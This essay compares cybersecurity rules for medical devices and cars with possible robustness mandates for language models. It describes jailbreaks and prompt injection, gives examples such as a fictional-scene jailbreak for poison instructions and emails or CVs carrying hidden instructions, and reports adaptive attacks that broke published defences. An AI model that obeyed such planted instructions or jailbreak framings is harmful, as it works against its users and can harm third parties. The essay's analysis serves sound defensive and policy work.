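# What cybersecurity rules for medical devices and cars suggest about mandating robustness in language models

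## Medical devices, cars and language models as products under attack

Medical devices and cars contain software that attackers can reach over a network, and regulators treat the security of that software as part of the product's safety. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it will keep an internet-capable medical device secure before selling it. In the European Union, a carmaker must get official approval of a new model's cybersecurity before selling the model. Under both sets of rules, a product may have flaws, but the maker must look for weaknesses, limit the harm they can do, and keep dealing with new ones after the sale.

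Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, have a similar problem. They write text or take actions in response to their input, and attackers can make them misbehave by choosing that input carefully. A legislator who wants to require more resistance to such attacks could borrow from the rules for devices and cars, though it is not obvious how much of those rules would carry over.

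### An infusion pump with an open port

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. By May 2014, an independent researcher, Billy Rios, had found that one such pump, the LifeCare PCA made by the US company Hospira, accepted commands from unauthorized users. The pump accepted network connections on port 23 (a port is a numbered channel for such connections) and gave anyone who connected full control rights over its software without checking who they were, according to *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities*, an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

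The open port was a vulnerability, a weakness that a threat can exploit. An exploit is a working method of doing so, such as a sequence of commands. A vulnerability can exist for years without a known exploit. When the advisory came out in May 2015, CISA knew of no public exploit aimed at the pump, yet it gave the open port 10.0, the top score on the standard severity scale. That score reflects exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use the flaw. In the FDA's current guidance to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), exploitability likewise depends on feasibility and technical means, not on whether anyone has tried to exploit the flaw.

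Risk depends on both how likely an attack is and how bad its effects would be. Hospira maintained that nobody could operate the pump remotely, because a clinician had to program the dose while standing at it. An intruder could still alter the pump's configuration, and a second flaw let an unauthorised source replace its drug library, the stored drug information that the pump uses.

Hospira developed a patch (a software change that fixes a known flaw) in the form of a new software version that closed port 23 by default. When the advisory appeared, a year after government specialists had begun working with the company, the patch was still awaiting FDA review and had no release date. In the meantime, CISA advised hospitals to close unused ports themselves and to isolate the pumps from the internet and untrusted systems. Isolation is a compensating control, a measure that reduces the risk from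 a vulnerability without fixing it.

Compensating controls have drawbacks of their own. Other Hospira pumps had the same open port, and *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities*, an advisory from the US government response team ICS-CERT, suggested disconnecting them from the wireless network as a last resort. Staff would then have to update each pump's drug library by hand, which ICS-CERT warned was laborious and prone to entry errors, so disconnecting the pumps would reduce the risk of an attack but add a risk of mistakes.

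Residual risk is the risk left after the safeguards. For example, an attacker who had already broken into the isolated part of the hospital's network could still reach the port. The FDA sorts vulnerabilities by their residual risk of patient harm. It calls the risk "controlled" if it is acceptably low, and "uncontrolled" if it is unacceptable because the safeguards are inadequate. So the same open port could count as controlled in a hospital with a well-divided network and uncontrolled in a hospital without one. The category depends on both the device and where it is used, which will matter for a language model that thousands of companies use in different ways.

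### From laboratory demonstrations to section 524B

Concern about the security of medical devices began with demonstrations by researchers, not attacks by criminals. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted four such demonstrations by then. In the first, in 2008, an academic team attacked an implantable defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into rhythm. According to the University of Washington, the team used an inexpensive software radio in bench tests to read a hypothetical patient's name and diagnosis from the device's signals. The team then switched off the therapy settings, so that the defibrillator would not respond to a dangerous heart rhythm, and sent further commands that made it deliver a shock. Another team disabled an insulin pump in 2010. In 2011 two security experts, working separately, changed the amount of insulin a pump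 dispensed. One of the four demonstrations worked from about 300 feet away. All took place in controlled settings, and no patients were harmed.

The auditors' more damaging finding was that the FDA had considered accidental threats, such as radio interference, but not deliberate ones when it reviewed the defibrillator and the insulin pump in 2001 and 2006, before researchers attacked them. The agency told GAO that until recently it had not regarded intentional attacks as a realistic possibility. Experts the auditors interviewed also warned against overcorrecting, because strict access controls could lock an emergency doctor out of a patient's pacemaker and security features drain the batteries of implanted devices.

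The FDA responded with non-binding guidance on security before sale in 2014 and after sale in 2016. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world with ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and makes the systems relying on them unusable). Two later discoveries, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, exposed flaws in communications software that many manufacturers had bought from other companies, so a single mistake appeared in a broad range of devices. In 2020 a ransomware attack forced a German hospital to divert patients. The FDA cites all of these as reasons for its present approach.

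That list does not include a record of patients harmed through hacked devices. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page collects eighteen alerts issued between June 2013 and January 2025, on products such as pacemakers, insulin pumps, patient monitors and gene sequencers. The agency knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident in any of those cases, and of no device in clinical use that anyone purposely targeted. Adverse-event reporting may well miss some attacks, since a hospital that sees a pump fail has little reason to suspect an intruder. Still, lawmakers acted without waiting for deaths, mainly because attacks had been shown to be possible and hospitals had been disrupted.

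Congress made security a legal condition of sale with section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which became law on 29 December 2022. It covers "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the duties apply to submissions made from 29 March 2023. A device already on the market comes under them only if its maker changes it in a way that requires a new review. This enforceable rule came about fifteen years after the defibrillator experiment, and it still did not cover much of the older equipment.

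### The Jeep Cherokee recall and UN Regulation No. 155

The best-known demonstration of an attack on a car took place in July 2015, when Andy Greenberg, a writer for *Wired*, drove a Jeep Cherokee along a St. Louis highway. Two researchers remotely blasted the stereo, turned on the wipers and cut the engine, as PBS News Hour reported. Since 2010 researchers had been showing that they could affect a car's physical systems by injecting messages into its internal network, but critics had replied that an attacker would need close physical access. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered that objection by remotely taking control of some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Cherokee.

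They got into the car through a weakness similar to the pump's. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, admitted in a chronology for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that a communications port on the car's radio unit had been left open by mistake and accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. The company had known of the weakness since January 2014, when an outside firm found it in a penetration test, a trial attack that a company commissions on its own product. It began closing the port on newly built cars in July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models got the fix in July 2015, the same month as the highway demonstration.

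FCA US released the software update on 16 July 2015. *Wired* published its article on 21 July, and on the same day NHTSA asked the company for a safety recall. By 23 July the mobile carrier, Sprint, had blocked access to the port across its national network, and FCA US had agreed to the recall while denying that the vulnerability was a legal "defect". FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the number of vehicles at 1,416,903. The filing also describes the attack as requiring extensive technical knowledge, a long period of programming and physical access to a vehicle. This seems inconsistent with a remote attack on an unaltered car, but physical access was probably needed only to develop the method.

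The two remedies reached drivers at very different speeds. Sprint's block protected cars from long-range attack within days and asked nothing of their owners. The patch had to go into each car separately, from a USB drive or at a dealer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) allows a rough timeline:

| Date of report | Vehicles remedied | Share of those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
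| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

After the carrier's block, an attacker within about 30 metres could still try a short-range wireless connection to the roughly 3% of cars whose owners subscribed to a mobile hotspot. This residual risk remained until a further measure on 27 July closed the short-range route. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a summary of the regulator's follow-up inquiry, mentions 30 complaints and field reports from people who suspected hacking. Twenty-six of them arrived after the magazine article, and investigators confirmed none.

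NHTSA had dealt with the Jeep under general vehicle-safety law, after the cars were on the road. UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) moved the check to before the sale. Countries negotiated it through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and it entered into force in January 2021. It makes cybersecurity part of type approval, which a vehicle design needs before it can go on sale, and requires audits of the carmaker's own processes. In the European Union, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by Britain's vehicle approval authority, VCA, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to new vehicles of existing types since 7 July 2024, with later deadlines for models built in small series and for special-purpose vehicles.

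### What both regimes assume

The FDA's February 2026 guidance explicitly assumes that, because threats keep evolving, "no device is, or can be, completely secure". The agency adds that safeguards effective at approval may weaken as new methods of attack emerge. When the FDA published its 2014 guidance, Becker's Hospital Review quoted agency official Suzanne Schwartz making the same point: "There is no such thing as a threat-proof medical device".

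R155's definitions and duties rest on the same assumption. In UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the consolidated text, a "mitigation" is a measure that reduces risk but need not remove it. Carmakers must monitor vehicles already on the road, check whether their protections still work against new threats, and deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe". Under rules of this kind, a company breaks the law if it fails to look for vulnerabilities, takes no proportionate measures against them, or leaves a serious one open too long, but not merely because someone finds one in its product.

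This assumption has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker one, complete security is out of reach because unknown flaws surely remain. The pump and the Jeep fit only this reading, since engineers could close port 23 and so remove that route of attack. On the stronger reading, even a known flaw may be impossible to repair completely. Device and car regulators have seldom had to write rules for such flaws, but they may be normal in language models.

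### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and who can prevent them

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it misbehave. Two kinds of attack matter most here.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison, but then give the procedure when the user asks for a scene in a novel in which a chemist explains it. The attacker is the user, and any victim is likely to be a third party.

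In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the assistant follows it, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have had an account with the service.

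The vocabulary of device security can also describe attacks on language models. The FDA's definition of a vulnerability covers any exploitable weakness in an information system, its procedures, its internal controls or human behaviour. A model's tendency to follow instructions in an email easily fits that definition, and the particular email is the exploit. A patch is harder to define, because a change that defeats this email may leave the tendency intact.

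It is also less clear who should act. The provider is the company that develops and supplies a model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a bank that builds it into a customer-service assistant. A company that offers its own model to the public as a chatbot is both. Normally only the provider can retrain the model, while the deployer usually decides what it may read and do. In the email example, the deployer could have required the user's confirmation before any message left the account. The work was divided in the pump and Jeep cases too. The hospital could isolate the pump while Hospira worked on new software, and the quickest protection for the Jeep came from a phone company. The FDA calls device cybersecurity a shared responsibility, but section 524B places its duties on the company that seeks authorisation, and only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval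 under R155. Lawmakers writing rules for language models would have to decide whether one party can answer for the whole product in the same way.

The question is which of the duties that regulators wrote for imperfectly secure devices and cars would work for deployed language models. The candidates are an approval check before sale, threat modelling, patching, procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities, and inventories of software components. For a duty to work, regulators must be able to verify compliance, and compliance must reduce the harm that attackers do. Regulators can easily verify that a provider keeps a written security plan, but the plan may do little to reduce harm. Requiring a model to resist every jailbreak would hold its provider to a standard that the FDA has concluded no device manufacturer can meet.

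## How attacks on language models differ from software vulnerabilities

Hospira could fix the worst flaw in its infusion pump by closing port 23, and anyone could check the fix by trying to connect. A language model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions has no single location to fix, and nobody can test every text that might trigger it. Providers can make attacks succeed less often and take more work, and some have done so by large factors. But they can only show a regulator a success rate under particular test conditions, which depends heavily on how hard the tester tried.

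### A fault in the code and a learned tendency

A typical software vulnerability is a mistake in code or settings that people wrote. An engineer who learns of it can usually find and correct it, then write a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The fix removes that flaw, though the software surely has others. Engineers keep running the test so that they notice if a later change brings the flaw back.

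A language model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it produces the kind of text its developer wants. No line of code makes it obey an email or refuse a request for a poison recipe. When someone finds an input that gets around a refusal, the developer can train the model on similar inputs or filter what reaches it. Either measure changes the probability of misbehaviour across a wide range of inputs, and the developer has to estimate that change by testing a sample of them.

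Test samples cover very little of the range of possible inputs. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test, and an attacker can use thousands of tokens.

The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic ran each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. A percentage like this wouldn't be useful for describing the pump's open port, which accepted everyone who connected.

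A single exploit against an AI product can still look much like an ordinary bug. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. A specially written email could expose a user's data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw received a patch and an identifier in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711. Existing processes for handling vulnerabilities can therefore deal with one attack on one product. They have much more trouble with the weakness that made the attack possible, because an assistant that summarises email has to read messages from strangers.

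### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a problem that looks the same, called SQL injection. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a site builds each query by pasting the text from a search box into a line of SQL, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database run it, possibly copying or altering everything stored there.

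Programmers now prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database parses the command before filling the blank, so the text can only be a value to look up. Because the method does not need to recognise hostile input, it works equally well against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

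A language model receives everything in one sequence: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the web page or email it is supposed to work on. It then predicts the next token from all of it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, one candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

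Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to treat marked text as data. This makes an injection less likely to succeed, but the markers are also text, and the model has learned how to respond to them only from examples, whereas a database engine enforces the separation in its code. David C describes markers, training and detection as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

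He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should not use a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In the FDA's vocabulary, prompt injection would always leave some residual risk. Because his argument rests on how current models work, he says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. Someone might still design a model that handles trusted and untrusted text through separate channels.

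Two weeks later, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns a browser in which an AI agent can click, type and send messages for the user. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI had found this attack with its own automated attacker and trained the agent to resist it. Even so, it wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that firm guarantees are hard to give. The admission is more credible because a company selling a browser agent has reason to play the problem down, though it is also convenient for a company that may have to answer for a successful attack.

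Jailbreaks have no fix equivalent to parameterised queries, because they would remain possible even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data. A chatbot's user is entitled to give it instructions, so the model has to judge whether each request is acceptable. That judgement legitimately depends on context, since a toxicologist may need an answer that a poisoner should not get, and both can send exactly the same words.

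### What happens when attackers adapt

Until recently, many published defences looked nearly perfect. Their inventors had usually tested them on a fixed set of old attacks or with generic attack software not tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

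The researchers used automated methods that generate an input, score the result and try again, and they ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. The rates in the table are therefore best read as the success of a persistent attacker, not the chance that a single attempt gets through.

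| How the defence works | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers around the input | Above 95% success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% against RPO |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers; 96% against MetaSecAlign; every tested case for StruQ |
| Puts a separate detector beside the model | Above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
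| Relies on a hidden check | 76% against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design; every tested case for Data Sentinel |

The adaptive search broke these defences much more often than the original tests did. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. The rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. A regulator who had relied on the original tests would have approved defences that a determined attacker could easily defeat.

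Human participants did even better than the automated search, succeeding on every test in a selected subset where the search succeeded 69% of the time. But the human result counts a test as a success if anyone in a large group succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how an average attacker would do.

These results may not predict how well commercial products would resist attack. Nasr and colleagues mostly examined research defences one at a time, picked whichever attack they thought most likely to work, and warn that the rates are not comparable across defences. They also consider detectors worth having, since these stop some careless or opportunistic attackers. Their most important point for a legislator is that a failed attack never proves a defence is robust, because a better attacker may succeed later. A tester can only try very hard to break the defence and report having failed.

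Some of the best evidence on jailbreaks measures the effort they take instead of their success rates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a whole range of forbidden requests, in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. This measure of effort is close to the FDA's notion of exploitability.

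Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, one example of such protection, are filters on a model's inputs and outputs, trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier, stricter version without finding a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that screens all traffic with a filter that uses little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, counting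 both correct and mistaken refusals, and 1,700 hours of attacks on it produced no universal jailbreak.

### Attack rates in 2026 system cards

Developers now publish attack rates for the models they sell. Anthropic's September card includes a prompt injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US government testing institutes and several developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 6.5% for the earlier Claude Fable 5, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the most robust model from another company), and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. The comparison between companies is rough because Gray Swan tested rival models through their public interfaces,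 where the safeguards may have differed.

Those attacks were fixed in advance. For a second test, Gray Swan trained an attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Some runs included Anthropic's prompt injection detectors, which inspect incoming material before the model acts on it.

| Model, with extended reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded, no detectors | Scenarios broken, no detectors | Attempts that succeeded, with detectors | Scenarios broken, with detectors |
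|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 looked much more robust on the fixed benchmark than against the trained attacker. On the benchmark's coding section, a set of 15 attempts broke it 0.3% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded on 9.26% of individual attempts. The scenarios also differed, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Sonnet 5, from a less capable tier of Anthropic's range, did much better than either Fable model, so robustness does not simply increase with general ability.

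Anthropic points out that the second test deliberately favours the attacker. A real attacker usually does not know exactly how the target is set up, and 200 attempts might attract attention. These are fair reasons not to treat 9.26% as a forecast, but they are less persuasive as reasons to prefer the lower number, because attackers can often open an account with the same product and practise there.

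How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reported results from the card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Approving a model once for all its uses would require averaging results from settings this different or using the worst result. The infusion pump raised the same difficulty.

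OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injections and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, which arrive in outside material such as web pages. OpenAI says in a safety overview that another model, GPT-6 Astra, handled adversarial requests from human testers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. A buyer can learn from this that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether either model would withstand Gray Swan's trained attacker.

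### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt offers little comfort if attempts are cheap. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. To keep it down to 1% over 200 attempts, a provider would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 20,000.

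Real results do not follow the formula closely. With Fable 5.1's detectors on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt in every scenario had that same independent chance, 200 attempts would break 98% of the scenarios, but Gray Swan's attacker broke 18 of 40 (45%). For Opus 5, the formula predicts 54%, and the observed figure was 28%. In the graphical-interface tests of Opus 4.6, the attacker's success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200, a level that independent attempts would have passed before the tenth.

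The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. If 2% of attempts succeed in half of the scenarios and none succeed in the other half, the average success rate is 1%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 87% of scenarios will be broken within 200 attempts. Just under half actually will be, because the other half can't be broken. When difficulty varies like this, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many scenarios an attacker will break and hides the fact that some are almost certain to break.

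Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so a rate measured on first attempts will be too low for later ones. Anthropic notes that an attacker can also send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If a thousand agents run the same model with the same settings, they are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A given email usually compromises none of them, but one that works may compromise many at once. The Jeep was similar, because every affected car had the same open port.

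The same caution applies to layers of protection. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but as many as 10% if the same wording fools both. Anthropic pairs its detectors on incoming material with a filter that blocks dangerous actions, and these are less likely to fail on the same attacks than two filters reading the same text. Still, Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones.

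A provider can also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C recommends logging what a model does and watching for failed actions, since an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works. A deployed model's provider can see its traffic, which is one of the few advantages the model has over a pump on a hospital network. This advantage disappears if the attacker can refine the attack elsewhere, for instance on a downloaded copy of the same model.

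### Limiting what a deceived model can do

If some attacks will always get through, designers can try to limit what a successful attacker gains. David C advises developers to rely on safeguards outside the model, in ordinary software that behaves the same way every time. He also repeats a rule, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose material it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was already allowed to do.

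The rule gives strong protection but removes much of the product's usefulness. An email assistant, for example, is useful because it can read a message from a stranger and then check the user's calendar, find a file and reply. According to The Record, one person who proposed such a rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tries to keep more of the usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Bob's latest email. CaMeL splits the job up as follows:

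1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find Bob's latest email, extract an address from it, send the minutes to that address.
2. Another model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before any action it checks that record against a set of rules, such as a rule that confidential minutes may go only to people who attended.

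If Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the system won't forward it, because the list of steps was complete before any model read the email. This is fairly close to a parameterised query, with the user's request as the command and the email as the value in the blank. A hidden instruction could still make the value false, for example by causing the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the design also needs the rules.

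On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, against 84% for a system with no defence. That drop is modest, but the benchmark probably understates it for some uses. For a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", the right steps depend on what the emails say, so they can't be fixed in advance. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the user will constantly be asked for confirmation and may start approving requests without reading them. CaMeL also doesn't protect against an email that only causes a misleading summary, or against a user who wants a forbidden answer.

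Measures of this kind are compensating controls, like the isolation of the pump or Sprint's block on the Jeep's port. Deployers and even users can take some of them. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to give it narrow tasks. A duty to limit what a model can do after a successful attack would be easier to verify than a duty to make the model resistant to attack, because an inspector can read a list of permissions.

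### Whether robustness can be measured well enough to require it

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier's blunt statement of the pessimistic view: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." This is still literally true, and it would be just as true of pumps and cars. Regulators need a way to tell a careful manufacturer from a careless one, and a measure too unstable to do that would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

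Some evidence suggests that measured attack success rates are unstable. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, gives an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70% for the model of the same name with the same number of attempts, or 2.42% with detectors. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios would explain the increase. But then the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model, and a provider could pass a fixed threshold in June and fail it in September without changing anything. Gray Swan also had to correct earlier results because runs labelled as having extended reasoning off actually had it on.

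People can also disagree about whether an attack on a language model succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already in public sources. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 to build a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but while doing so it described how someone could put such a list together, and it is unclear whether a tester should score that as a refusal. Success is usually easier to judge with prompt injection, because a tester can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

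The optimistic view rests on evidence that models have become harder to attack. The attack success rate on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark at 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Detectors cut the adaptive attacker's success on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. The British institute's experts went from needing minutes of work to needing hours. These are real gains, and several of the results came from outside testers.

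In the same data, success on the fixed attacks fell by a factor of six, but the adaptive attacker's success rate without detectors fell only from 9.70% to 9.26%. A law that rewarded good results on a fixed set of attacks would have credited Anthropic with a large improvement that gave little protection against an adaptive attacker. So the case for requiring measurement is stronger than the case for requiring any particular score. Whatever role a law gave the results, they would be useful only if they came from adaptive attacks and were reported with the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards in use.

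A robustness rule would also need to measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe from jailbreaks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In the September tests, Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of legitimate ones, while Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% and helped with 96.9%. Security staff who need help with legitimate requests might reasonably prefer Opus 5, but a rule that measured only refusals would encourage its provider to make it refuse more.

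## The legal standard and the checks before sale

A regulator that cannot demand a perfectly secure product needs a requirement it can prove a company has failed to meet. US device law and R155 both let officials keep a product off the market if the company's evidence about its security work is inadequate. Neither sets a limit on how many attacks may succeed. Language models may need a measurable standard in addition to a requirement for evidence, if anyone can write a reliable one.

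### Section 524B, clause by clause

Section 524B, which fills less than a page of the U.S. Code, covers anyone who asks the FDA to authorise a cyber device by one of five routes. One is the 510(k) notification, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The applicant must give the FDA whatever information it requires to ensure that the device meets the law's security requirements.

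The definition of a cyber device counts only software and vulnerable features that the applicant validated, installed or authorised. The device must also be able to connect to the internet, a condition the FDA reads broadly. A USB or serial port is enough, even if the applicant never intended the device to go online.

The law then sets four requirements, but Congress made violating only one of them a prohibited act under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

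| Paragraph | What the company must do | On the list of prohibited acts? |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale | No |
| (b)(2) | Maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are "cybersecure", and make patches available | Yes |
| (b)(3) | Provide a software bill of materials, a list of the product's software components | No |
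| (b)(4) | Meet any further requirements the FDA sets by regulation | No |

The Act allows injunctions and criminal penalties for prohibited acts. A company that lets its security processes lapse after authorisation is breaking the law, even if nobody attacks the device. A missing plan or component list matters mainly at the application stage, when the FDA can refuse authorisation. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that section 524B ties cybersecurity to the FDA's older power to require reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, so the agency can now deny authorisation on cybersecurity grounds alone. It also discusses enforcement under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money that companies obtained from it through false claims.

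Congress defined neither "reasonable assurance" nor "cybersecure". The duty in (b)(2) is to maintain processes that provide the assurance, not to prevent every hack.

The FDA may exempt individual devices or whole categories. The statute gives no criteria for exemptions, but the agency must publish a list of them. A note to the statute preserves the FDA's older authority over device safety, including for devices it authorised before the law passed.

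Enforcement was lenient at first. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA did not intend to turn applications away before 1 October 2023 solely because cybersecurity information was missing. Since then, according to the FDA, an electronic 510(k) submission goes on hold if its cybersecurity section has inaccurate answers or lacks the relevant attachments. This check is easy to run, but it only shows that the documents exist.

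### The evidence the FDA asks for

Most of the technical detail is in the FDA's guidance, which is not binding. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The company would still have to persuade the reviewers, so the guidance probably carries more weight than its legal status suggests. The FDA can also update guidance quickly because it doesn't need a new statute, and it replaced its June 2025 guidance in February 2026.

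The FDA recommends that companies submit several kinds of test results:

- Requirements tests show that the company built each security feature it planned.
- Threat mitigation tests show that each safeguard works against the threat it is meant to counter.
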